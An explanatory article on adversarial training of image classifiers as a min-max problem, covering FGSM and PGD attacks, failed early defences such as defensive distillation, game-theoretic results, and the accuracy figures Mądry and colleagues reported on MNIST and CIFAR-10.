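# Adversarial training with projected gradient descent as a min-max problem

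## What are adversarial examples, and what defences existed before 2017?

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model resistant to inputs deliberately altered to cause errors. An algorithm searches for small changes to each training example that make the model fail, and the model then trains on the altered examples. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology posed this as a min-max problem, in which the goal is to find the weights that minimise the network's error under the worst small change to each image. They searched for that change with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps that raise the network's error. They also conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD, and argued that a resistant network has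 to be larger than an ordinary one.

### Classifiers and gradients

An image classifier is a function that takes an image and returns a label. The image is represented as a vector x with one number per pixel (three per pixel for a colour picture), and the function depends on many adjustable numbers, called the weights θ. A neural network classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The network returns the class with the highest probability.

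Training requires a measure of error, the loss L(θ, x, y), where y is the correct label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. It is close to 0 when that probability is 0.99 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases. Training repeatedly moves the weights a small step against this gradient, using a small batch of examples each time.

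Backpropagation also yields the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, with the weights held fixed. This gradient has one entry per pixel value, which gives how fast the loss would rise if that value increased. An attacker can raise the loss by moving the pixels along this gradient, just as training lowers it by moving the weights against the gradient with respect to the weights.

### The discovery of 2013

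In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" for an input changed slightly and on purpose so that a model misclassifies it. For an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r, in Euclidean length, such that the network labels x + r as l and every pixel stays between 0 and 1. Neural networks are too irregular for this problem to be solved exactly, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss for label l, using L-BFGS, a general-purpose gradient-based optimisation routine. This worked for every image and network they tried, usually with changes that a person could hardly see.

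Adversarial changes cause far more errors than random noise. One small network for handwritten digits, with two hidden layers of 200 units, got every training image wrong after adversarial changes that averaged 0.065 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors on the same network. Of the images made to fool that network, 20.3% also fooled a smaller one with 100 units per layer. Some adversarial examples even fooled networks trained on entirely different images, so they could not be accidents of a single training run.

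### Threat models and the two standard datasets

Whether a network is robust depends on the threat model, which specifies what changes the attacker may make and what the attacker knows. The allowed changes form the perturbation set, and a single number, the budget ε, sets its size.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes three common ways to measure a change to an image: the number of altered pixels (L0), the Euclidean distance between the images (L2), and the largest change to any one pixel (L∞). Most work on PGD training uses L∞. The L∞ ball around an image contains all inputs in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε, so the attacker may alter every pixel at once. This is a crude measure of whether two images look the same to a person, because a photograph shifted sideways by one pixel looks identical to the original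 but usually lies far outside the ball. Carlini and Wagner take no position on which distance is best, and Mądry and colleagues leave better measures of visual similarity to future research.

Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the target network. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the network's design and weights and computes adversarial examples on it directly. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes them on another network, perhaps one trained for the purpose, and then tries them on the target. Transfer attacks are usually weaker, but they don't require the target's weights, so keeping the weights secret is poor protection.

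Two small image datasets are the main benchmarks. MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, in greyscale at 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 has colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. The usual ℓ∞ budgets are 0.3 for MNIST, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 8 for CIFAR-10, on a scale from 0 to 255, which is about 0.03 on the MNIST scale. The MNIST budget can be much larger because nearly every pixel is either ink or blank paper, and a digit stays readable when the contrast drops. The budget must stay below 0.5, because at that size an attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey square, from which no classifier can recover the label.

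### One gradient step, and then several

The L-BFGS search was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single formula, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and the sign function keeps only the sign of each entry. Every pixel therefore moves up or down by the full budget, in whichever direction raises the loss.

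The formula follows from treating the loss as linear near x. A small change δ then raises the loss by approximately the sum, over all pixels, of each pixel's change times its gradient entry. Each pixel contributes separately to this sum, so the increase is largest when every pixel changes by the full amount the ℓ∞ limit allows, in the direction given by the sign of its gradient entry. For a linear classifier with two classes, the result is exact. FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised such a classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99% on the task of telling threes from sevens.

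Goodfellow and colleagues also argued that adversarial examples exist because deep networks are too linear, whereas earlier explanations had blamed the networks' extreme irregularity. Suppose a classifier computes a weighted sum of n pixels, and the weights have average size m. An attacker who moves each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by ε·m·n. For an MNIST digit, with 784 pixels and a budget of 0.25, the shift is 196m. Each pixel changes only a little, but all the changes shift the sum in the same direction, while random changes would mostly cancel out.

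The evidence for the linear explanation was good but indirect. FGSM, which is derived by treating the network as linear, caused an 89.4% error rate on a deep, nonlinear network for MNIST. When that kind of network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial example, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time, which would explain why the examples transfer between models. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as generally accepted.

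Later measurements went against the linear explanation. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the input space into regions and apply a different linear function in each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its FGSM version lie in different regions, and that a line in the FGSM direction crosses significantly more regions than a line in a random direction. The network is therefore less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one, although the explanation assumes it is close to linear there. FGSM can still work, since many small bends may leave the overall slope roughly intact, but there is no reason to expect one straight step to find the worst point in the ball.

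Taking several steps is the obvious remedy. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) repeated the FGSM step with a small step size α, recomputing the gradient each time and clipping every pixel back to within ε of its original value. They set α to 1 on the 0 to 255 scale and, for ε = 8, took ten steps, two more than needed to reach the edge of the ball. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, iterated attacks fooled the classifier more often than FGSM did and with finer changes. Many adversarial images still fooled it after being printed and photographed with a phone. Mądry and colleagues regard this iterated method as essentially PGD.

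### Why the early defences inspired no confidence

Goodfellow and colleagues also proposed a defence against their attack. They trained on a loss that gave equal weight to each original image and its FGSM version, which reduced the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* that an ImageNet network trained on one-step examples resisted one-step attacks but had little resistance to others, including iterated attacks.

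Defensive distillation, introduced in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015), looked stronger. It trains two networks in succession. The first learns from the ordinary labels, but its logits are divided by a constant T, the "temperature", before the softmax. This makes its probabilities less extreme. A second network of the same design then trains at the same temperature, using those probabilities as its labels, and T is set back to 1 when the network is used. The group tested the defence with an attack that makes large changes to a few pixels. The attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. In July 2016, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defence also worked against FGSM.

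That same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016) showed in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that a network trained with its logits divided by a temperature T of 100 compensates by making them roughly 100 times larger. When T returns to 1, the softmax produces probabilities of almost exactly 1 and 0, and the gradient nearly vanishes. If there are two classes and the correct one's logit is 5 higher, the softmax gives the other class a probability of about 0.7%, and the gradient is still usable. If the difference is 500, that probability is so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero. The original attack could avoid the softmax by computing its gradients from the logits, but it then treated all logit changes as equally important, including those that had no effect on the final probabilities. The larger logits made this flaw much worse.

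Defensive distillation therefore left the adversarial examples in place and only made them harder to find by following the gradient, which researchers now call gradient masking. Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by the temperature T again before computing the gradient, made two other minor changes, and succeeded on 96.4% of images by altering 36 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded 86% of the time and needed 45 pixels. In August they published three new attacks, one for each distance measure, and reported that these succeeded on every image against both distilled and ordinary networks.

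Methods that try to detect adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly did no better; *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) recounts that a Carlini and Wagner attack got past ten of them. The problem was how researchers tested their defences. A network's accuracy under one attack is only an upper limit on its accuracy under the worst attack, and tuning a defence against known attacks can raise the measured accuracy while the worst-case accuracy stays near zero. Carlini and Wagner advised designers to find out why an attack fails before treating the failure as evidence of robustness.

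### Robust optimisation and the precursors of 2015

Mądry and colleagues wanted to first define the whole class of attacks that a network should withstand, then train it to withstand them. They trace the mathematics to the statistician Abraham Wald, who from 1939 onwards developed a theory of decisions under uncertainty in which the best rule has the smallest maximum risk. Robust optimisation applies the same idea to planning problems with inexact data. The planner specifies an uncertainty set, which contains all the values that the data might take, and looks for the solution whose worst outcome over that set is best. If a machine might make between 80 and 100 parts a day, the planner promises no more than 80. The set must have limits, because no plan works for arbitrary data. The standard reference is *Robust Optimization* (2009), a book by Aharon Ben-Tal, Laurent El Ghaoui and Arkadi Nemirovski.

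For a classifier, the ℓ∞ ball around each image can serve as the uncertainty set. Goodfellow and colleagues had already noted that adversarial training can be seen as minimising the worst-case error, and in November 2015 two groups independently defined the problem that way. In *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015) minimised the sum, over the training images, of the largest loss that a change of limited size can cause. They found each change using a linear approximation, in effect a single step. On MNIST, with changes limited by Euclidean length, their network had 96.3% accuracy against the strongest attack they tried, compared with 90.4% for Goodfellow's method and 50.1% for ordinary training.

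Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, explicitly derived the same objective from robust optimisation. They mentioned PGD as one way to search for the worst change, but judged a full search at every training step impractical, so they also took only one step of the search. The network trained with their ℓ∞ version correctly classified 80% of 1,203 MNIST images that had all fooled the original network. This test was lenient because the images were aimed at a different network, and for attacks on the new network itself they relied on FGSM. Mądry and colleagues point to the reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, which is large enough for an attacker to turn every image grey. That accuracy reflects the weakness of FGSM.

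The min-max objective therefore predated 2017. The MIT group added the use of multi-step attacks for both training and testing. Kurakin and colleagues had tried training on iterated examples on ImageNet, saw no benefit, and speculated that much larger models might be necessary. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the MIT group did obtain networks that resisted such attacks. They also studied the inner problem, the search for the worst change to a given image, which both 2015 papers had treated as too hard to solve properly. When they restarted PGD from many random points in the ball, it kept reaching different adversarial examples with very similar losses.

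## What does it mean to train a classifier as a min-max problem?

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that minimise E[L(θ, x, y)], the average loss over images x and labels y from the distribution that produces the data. Mądry and colleagues let an attacker change each image before the network classifies it, and they minimise the robust loss ρ(θ) instead:

min over θ of ρ(θ), where ρ(θ) = E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

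Here S is the perturbation set. Because the maximum is inside the average, the attacker chooses a separate change for each image, and the choice can depend on the weights and the correct label. In practice, the average runs over the training images.

The formula nests one optimisation problem inside another. In the inner maximisation, the weights stay fixed and the attacker looks for the allowed change that raises the loss most. In the outer minimisation, the defender looks for weights that make this worst loss small on average. Earlier attacks can be seen as approximate solutions to the inner problem, and earlier defences as approximate solutions to the outer one. FGSM approximates the inner maximum in a single step, and the iterated attack of Kurakin and colleagues does so in several. Training on FGSM examples addresses the outer problem using a linear approximation of the inner maximum,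 and training against several different attacks replaces that approximation with a more thorough search. Some attacks, such as the L-BFGS attack of 2013, reverse the inner problem by finding the smallest change that causes an error, instead of the highest loss for a fixed size of change.

### The linear case

Because FGSM is exact for a linear classifier with two classes, the worst loss has a simple formula. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the classifier compute the score w·x, the weighted sum of the inputs. The margin y(w·x) is positive when the classifier is right. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), is the two-class form of cross-entropy and always falls as the margin rises, so the attacker only needs to make the margin as small as possible. FGSM lowers it by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The worst loss is

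log(1 + e^(−(y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁)))

Take w = (2, −1), x = (0.5, 0.2), label +1 and ε = 0.1. The original margin is 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8, which gives a loss of 0.371. The attacker lowers the first input to 0.4 and raises the second to 0.3. This reduces the margin by 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3, to 0.5, and raises the loss to 0.474.

*Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2024) uses the general version of this formula, which covers other measures of distance. If the budget limits the Euclidean length of the change, the margin falls by ε times the Euclidean length of w, which is about 0.22 in the example. The outer problem is also manageable in the linear case because the worst loss is a convex function of the weights, so training cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is worse than the global one. Neither the inner nor the outer problem is as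 manageable for deep networks, whose loss is neither concave in the input nor convex in the weights.

### The link to regularisation

The term ε‖w‖₁ has an effect similar to regularisation, which adds a penalty to the training loss to discourage extreme or complicated solutions. Suppose the weights in the example were (1.6, 0) instead of (2, −1). The margin before the attack would still be 0.8, so the ordinary loss on this example would be the same for both sets of weights. But the attacker could lower the margin only to 0.64, and the worst loss would be 0.423 instead of 0.474. Min-max training minimises the worst loss, so it favours the weights with the smaller sum of absolute values.

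Lasso and ridge regression are standard statistical methods that use such penalties. Lasso penalises the sum of the absolute weights and tends to set many of them to zero, while ridge regression penalises the sum of their squares. Ribeiro and colleagues describe ℓ∞ adversarial training of linear models as similar to Lasso, and Euclidean adversarial training as similar to ridge regression. When they predicted traits of 504 lines of wheat from their genomes, ℓ∞ training with a default budget explained 35% of the variance, against 38% for a Lasso whose penalty they had tuned by cross-validation. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) also connects adversarial training to methods that shrink a model's parameters. The match with Lasso is not exact for classification, because adversarial training puts the penalty inside the logistic loss. Once an example has a large margin,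 the loss is nearly flat, so lowering ‖w‖₁ further barely reduces the loss on that example. Lasso adds its penalty outside the loss, so the penalty's strength does not depend on how well the model fits.

A related result holds for nonlinear classifiers. *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* (Bungert and Schmitt, 2026) builds on earlier work about two-class problems in which the defender may choose any decision rule and the loss counts errors. An attacker can turn a correct answer into an error only if the decision boundary lies within ε of the image. The robust error rate is therefore the ordinary error rate plus the share of images that the classifier gets right but that lie within ε of the boundary. For small ε, this share is roughly ε times the length of the boundary, with stretches where images are common weighted more heavily. Min-max training thus favours short boundaries that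 avoid dense regions of the data.

For small budgets, this penalty moves the boundary only a little. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) compares the best robust classifier with the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible ordinary error rate. Under mild conditions on the data, the distance between the two boundaries is at most proportional to ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and at most proportional to √ε if it has corners. This result assumes that the defender can choose any decision region, but a network of limited size may not be able to represent the best one.

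### What a small robust loss guarantees

Mądry and colleagues valued the min-max objective chiefly because a robust loss near zero rules out every attack in the threat model, including attacks not yet invented. If a network misclassifies an image, it gives the correct class a probability of at most 1/2, so the cross-entropy loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.693. If the worst loss for an image is below 0.693, then no allowed change can fool the network on that image. The robust loss is the average of these worst losses, so it also limits how many images can reach the threshold. If it is 0.05, then at most 0.05/0.693 of the images, about 7%, can have an adversarial example within S.

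This reasoning depends on the true inner maximum. An attack returns one point in S, and the loss there is at most the maximum. In the linear example, an attacker who moved only the first input would measure a loss of 0.437, when the true worst value is 0.474. For a deep network, no formula gives the maximum, and a low loss under PGD shows only that PGD found no point with a higher loss. A proof of robustness requires an upper bound on the maximum, which certified defences compute. Mądry and colleagues settled for a narrower kind of security, against attackers who rely on gradients. They compared it to cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing time can break it.

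The guarantee also covers only the chosen set S. With ε = 0.3 instead of 0.1, the margin in the linear example would fall from 0.8 to −0.1 and the classifier would be wrong. A small robust loss also does not rule out errors on images shifted sideways, which usually lie outside the ℓ∞ ball. The guarantee applies to the distribution over which the loss is averaged, so a small robust loss on the training images does not ensure a small one on new images. With PGD training, the gap can be large.

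### Saddle points and the order of play

Mądry and colleagues call their objective a saddle point problem. Strictly speaking, a saddle point is a pair of choices, one by the defender and one by the attacker, such that neither can do better by changing only their own choice. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. The min-max objective requires less, because the defender chooses weights first and the attacker responds after seeing them, as in a white-box attack on a finished network. *A Scenario Approach to the Robustness of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems* (2025) therefore treats adversarial training as a sequential game. Its solution is a "global minimax point", which consists of the weights with the smallest worst-case loss and a worst-case response to them.

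Moving second is an advantage, because a player who knows the opponent's choice can exploit it. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example on the number line. Half of the data points have label −1 and sit at 0. The rest have label +1 and sit at −1 or 1 with equal probability. The attacker may move each point by up to 1. The defender chooses between two classifiers. Classifier A returns +1 only for points below −1/2, and classifier B returns +1 only for points above 1/2. Without an attack, each has an error rate of 1/4.

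If the defender commits to A, the attacker swaps the points at 0 and −1. A already misclassifies the points at 1, so the error rate is 100%. Committing to B also gives an error rate of 100%. But if the defender tosses a coin for each input to choose between A and B, and the attacker cannot see the result, the error rate falls to 75%. The attacker can still move every point labelled +1 to 0, where both classifiers return −1. But the attacker can move a point that starts at 0 either to −1, where only A misclassifies it, or to 1, where only B does, so these points cause an error only half the time.

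If the attacker commits first and always moves the points at 0 to 1, the defender picks A and the error rate is only 50%. To prevent this, the attacker also has to toss a coin and send each of these points to −1 or 1. The error rate is then 75% whichever classifier the defender uses. When both players toss coins, neither can gain by deviating alone, so this is a mixed Nash equilibrium. The example depends on restricting the defender to A and B, because a classifier that always returned −1 would have an error rate of 50% under any attack.

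Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, had already proved a more general negative result for two-class problems. No equilibrium exists if neither player randomises and the attacker is penalised even slightly for changing inputs. The penalty leads the attacker to move only points close enough to the boundary to cross it. This clears a strip beside the boundary of correctly classified points, leaving only a few points from the other class. The defender's best reply is to relabel the strip, but that shifts the boundary, so the attacker has to choose new points to move. Without the penalty, an equilibrium can exist. Pinot and colleagues give an example with two overlapping bell curves, where the attacker moves every point as far as allowed towards the boundary and the best boundary stays where it was. The objective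 of Mądry and colleagues includes no such penalty, so the negative result does not apply to it directly.

Meunier and colleagues proved that the order of play does not matter when both players can randomise, provided the loss is bounded and meets a mild continuity condition. The lowest average loss the defender can guarantee by moving first then equals the highest the attacker can guarantee by moving first. Approximate equilibria therefore exist to within any tolerance, and an exact one exists if the defender mixes a finite number of classifiers. The defender does not need to randomise when the loss is convex in the weights and the set of possible weights is convex, as with linear classifiers and logistic loss.

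The benefit of randomisation varied between experiments. On CIFAR-10, Pinot and colleagues reported 55% accuracy under a PGD attack adapted to their mixture of classifiers, compared with 42% for ordinary adversarial training. Meunier and colleagues trained mixtures of two to four networks and gained just over one percentage point, while training took four to twelve times as long. They kept the better of two runs for each mixture and cautioned that firm conclusions would need more experiments. These figures are accuracies under particular attacks, and a mixture is harder to attack than a single network because the same change to an input has to fool several networks. Part of the gain that Pinot and colleagues reported could therefore reflect a weak attack.

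The final classifier may not have to be random, even where randomisation helps in theory. According to *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024), one can draw several classifiers from a robust random mixture, fix them, and take a majority vote. With high probability, the vote's adversarial loss is close to the mixture's, and the number of classifiers needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of allowed changes.

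### Do solutions exist?

The min-max problem may not have a solution, even if we don't require an equilibrium, because the robust loss might approach a lower limit that no classifier reaches. Defining the robust loss also takes care. The worst loss over a ball involves infinitely many points, so mathematicians first have to show that its average is well defined. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) notes that researchers had no agreed definition of adversarial risk. It proves that two of the definitions in use are identical and studies when the game between attacker and classifier has Nash equilibria.

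By 2026, mathematicians had proved that solutions exist in the main idealised settings. Bungert and Schmitt list proofs for two classes with a loss that counts errors, for more than two classes, and for general losses. All of these proofs let the defender choose from a very large family of functions. In general, there may be many equally good solutions. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (Kim and Kwon, 2026) studies classifiers that return a probability for each class, so the defender can in effect randomise, and uses a loss of 1 minus the probability of the correct class. It shows that a best classifier and a best attack both exist in this setting. With two classes and suitably regular data, the best classifier is also unique, and the solutions computed from a finite sample approach it as the sample grows.

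These theorems do not extend to a particular neural network, whose fixed design limits the functions it can represent. They also do not show that training will find a solution. PGD training updates the weights using the gradient at whatever point the attack finds. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut only if the theorem's conditions hold.

### The surrogate-loss objection

Users of a classifier care about how many errors it makes. But the error count changes in jumps, and its gradient is zero between them, so neither the attacker nor the defender can optimise it with gradients. PGD training therefore uses a smooth surrogate loss, normally cross-entropy, for both. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that using a surrogate is sound for the defender but a mistake for the attacker.

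Cross-entropy divided by ln 2 is an upper bound on the classification error, because it is at least 1 when the network is wrong and at least 0 when it is right. A defender who lowers this bound also limits the error, but an attacker who raises it may achieve nothing, because the bound can rise while the error stays at zero.

Suppose there are three classes, the first is correct, and the attacker can reach two points in S. At one point the network returns the probabilities (0.40, 0.30, 0.30), so the answer is correct and the loss is −ln 0.40 = 0.916. At the other it returns (0.45, 0.55, 0), which is an error, but the loss is only −ln 0.45 = 0.799. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses the first point and misses the error. The gap between the two losses can be larger with more classes. A network that spreads its probability almost evenly over 1,000 classes can be correct with a loss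 of nearly 6.9, while an error between two almost equally likely classes has a loss of only about 0.7. This cannot happen with two classes, because the loss exceeds 0.693 exactly when the classifier is wrong.

Robey and colleagues also construct a case in which the attacker solves the inner problem perfectly but fails to cause a misclassification. A linear classifier with three classes computes the logits (−x₂, −x₁, x₁). At the point (0, −1) they are (1, 0, 0), so the classifier correctly returns class 1. The attacker may move the point by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.8. Cross-entropy is highest at (0, −0.2), where the logits are (0.2, 0, 0) and the loss is 0.970, but the classifier still returns class 1. Moving diagonally to about (0.57, −0.43) gives logits of roughly (0.43, −0.57, 0.57), so the classifier returns class 3, although the loss is only 0.920. A better optimiser would not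 help, because the point with the highest cross-entropy is still classified correctly.

An inequality in Robey and colleagues' paper limits the error whenever the true maximum of the cross-entropy is small, so their conclusion that the surrogate loss voids all guarantees about robustness is too strong. This guarantee does not apply in the three-class examples, where the worst losses are well above 0.693. It also fails to cover many images in CIFAR-10, because adversarially trained networks often misclassify more than half of the test images under attack, and the worst loss on those images cannot be small. In such cases, raising the cross-entropy and causing an error can be different goals.

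### Separate objectives for attacker and defender

Their remedy is to give each player a separate objective. For every wrong class j, the negative margin is the logit of class j minus the logit of the correct class. Ignoring ties, the network makes an error exactly when one of these differences is positive. The attacker therefore looks for the wrong class and the allowed change that together produce the largest difference. If the largest difference is positive, the change causes an error, and if it is negative, no adversarial example exists in S. The defender then minimises ordinary cross-entropy at the point the attacker finds. The game is no longer zero-sum, because the attacker's gain no longer equals the defender's loss.

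The resulting attack, BETA ("best targeted attack"), runs a separate search for each wrong class. Each search takes repeated gradient steps to increase the negative margin for its class, returning the image to the perturbation set after every step. BETA then keeps the image whose negative margin is largest. In BETA adversarial training, the defender updates the weights on that image, then repeats the process with the next one. The guarantee again assumes that the attacker finds the true maximum, which gradient steps on a deep network may miss.

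As an attack, BETA was about as strong as existing methods. Robey and colleagues compared it with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, on nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks. Accuracy under BETA was 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher than under AutoAttack, so BETA missed only a few adversarial examples, and it ran 5.11 times faster on average. With the same number of steps, one of AutoAttack's four attacks, which also targets one wrong class at a time, matched or slightly outperformed BETA on every network. The standard tests of 2023 therefore already largely avoided the problem, and the objection matters more for training than for evaluation.

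For the training experiments, they used a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8. They recorded accuracy at the point in training when the network did best on held-out images, and again at the end. APGD in the table is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

| Training method | Clean accuracy, best (%) | Under 10-step PGD, best / end (%) | Under APGD, best / end (%) |
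|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71 | 46.74 / 39.90 | 44.36 / 42.62 |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37 | 45.67 / 45.39 | 44.32 / 44.12 |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11 | 49.96 / 48.67 | 45.27 / 45.25 |

At the best point in training, the two ten-step methods are practically equal under APGD, so correcting the attacker's objective did not make the network noticeably more robust. Later in training, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell by almost seven points with PGD training, an instance of robust overfitting, but by only 0.3 points with BETA. Under APGD, it fell by 1.7 and 0.2 points, respectively. The APGD figure for the final PGD-trained network is less informative, though, because the weaker 10-step PGD attack found more errors.

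Robey and colleagues infer that the surrogate loss causes robust overfitting. The experiment supports this but does not prove it, because it covers only one network design and one dataset, and because BETA also changes the attack by searching separately for every wrong class. With those extra searches, BETA training takes significantly more computation than PGD training. Stopping PGD training at its best point gives about the same robust accuracy under APGD without the extra searches.

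## How does PGD training work, and how robust were the 2017 networks?

To train a network with PGD, Mądry and colleagues carry out these steps for each batch of images:

1. Move each image to a random point in its ℓ∞ ball by adding a random number between −ε and ε to every pixel.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, keeping the weights fixed.
3. Move every pixel up or down by a small step α, following the sign of its gradient entry.
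4. Project the image back into the perturbation set: any pixel more than ε from its original value returns to the limit, and every pixel stays within the valid range of brightness.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the attack has taken K steps.
6. Update the weights once, using the gradient of the loss on the altered images with their correct labels.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to the formula

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

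where xₜ is the image after t steps and Π is the projection.

For example, a pixel with an original value of 100 and a budget of 8 must stay between 92 and 108. If the random start puts it at 105 and its gradient entry is positive, a step of 2 takes it to 107. A second step takes it to 109, and the projection cuts it back to 108. The pixel then stays at 108 while its gradient entry remains positive. If changes elsewhere in the image turn that entry negative, the next step lowers the pixel to 106. FGSM can't make such corrections because it computes the gradient only once.

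On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of size 0.01 with ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10, they used 7 steps of size 2 with ε = 8. The steps add up to 0.4 and 14, more than enough to move a pixel from its original value to the edge of its allowed range.

The group used the sign of the gradient because it makes the step size easier to choose. The gradient can be tiny when the network is confident, and a step proportional to it would then barely move the image. Using the sign moves every pixel by α, however small the gradient is.

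PGD starts from a new random point each time training returns to an image, so Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in running it several times per image within one batch. The random start also helps against gradient masking, since a network's gradient may be misleading at the original image but useful nearby.

The drawback of PGD training is the extra computation. Each attack step requires a forward pass through the network to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient. The weight update requires one more of each, so training with K steps takes about K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training, which is about 8 times as much for the CIFAR-10 settings and 41 times for MNIST. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, report that 7-step PGD training of a wide CIFAR-10 network took 5,418 minutes (nearly four days), compared with 780 minutes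 for ordinary training.

### Accuracy under attack

The MNIST network had two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, followed by a layer of 1,024 units. With ordinary training, it correctly classified 99.2% of unchanged test images but only 6.4% of their FGSM versions. With PGD training, its accuracy was 98.8% on unchanged images, 95.6% under FGSM, and 93.2% under a 40-step PGD attack. The strongest attack ran 100 steps from each of 20 random starts, and an image counted as misclassified if any run succeeded. Accuracy under this attack was 89.3%.

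Mądry and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 in three ways. The table shows its accuracy in per cent at ε = 8.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 32.7 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| On PGD examples | 87.3 | 56.1 | 50.0 | 45.8 |

PGD training raised accuracy under the 20-step attack from 3.5% to 45.8% and lowered clean accuracy by about eight percentage points. Mądry and colleagues called the result significant but "still far from satisfactory". On both datasets, a longer search found about four percentage points more errors than the attack used in training. The group published its code and invited others to attack the networks. Later attacks lowered the reported accuracies further.

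Transfer attacks did less damage. The MNIST network kept at least 95.4% accuracy against every one the group tried. On CIFAR-10, the PGD-trained network kept 86.0% accuracy, almost its clean accuracy, against PGD examples computed on an ordinary network, but only 64.2% against those computed on a second PGD-trained network. An attacker without access to the weights therefore does much better by first training a robust copy. PGD examples transferred between two ordinary wide networks reduced accuracy to 0.0%.

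### Why training on FGSM examples failed

The FGSM-trained network in the table was more accurate on FGSM examples (95.1%) than on unchanged images (90.3%), so the attack had made the images easier to classify. Researchers call this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its changes to an image, so the pattern of those changes can reveal the label, and a network can learn to recognise that pattern instead of the object. Mądry and colleagues attribute label leaking to the very restricted set of examples that FGSM produces.

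Transfer tests show that the network was still vulnerable to single-step attacks. Its accuracy was 95.1% on FGSM examples computed on the network itself, but fell to 53.7% on those computed on an ordinary wide network. This was gradient masking, as with defensive distillation.

Training on FGSM examples can work if the perturbation budget is small enough. The loss is often nearly linear within a small ball, so a single step ends close to where PGD would.

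### What the MNIST network had learned

The MNIST network was small enough for Mądry and colleagues to inspect its weights. Its first layer had 32 filters, but the network used only three, and each of those had just one non-zero weight. Such a filter computes max(0, αx − β) for each pixel separately, where x is the pixel's brightness and α and β are constants (this α is unrelated to the step size). The result is zero for any pixel below a certain brightness, so the layer produces three copies of the image, each thresholded at a different brightness.

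Thresholding works well on MNIST because the images are nearly black and white. Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.5. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 can raise a background pixel from 0 to 0.3, but the filter's output stays at zero. The attacker can also lower an ink pixel from 1 to 0.7, which reduces the output from 0.5 to 0.2 but leaves it positive. Photographs contain many intermediate values that no threshold separates as cleanly, so the MNIST result is a poor guide to other kinds of image.

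A second PGD-trained network with different initial weights also ended up with only three threshold filters in its first layer. The final layers of both networks favoured some classes over others in similar ways, perhaps because certain digits are easier to attack and the networks came to need stronger evidence to predict them. Mądry and colleagues tried to build these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, but PGD fooled it on every test image.

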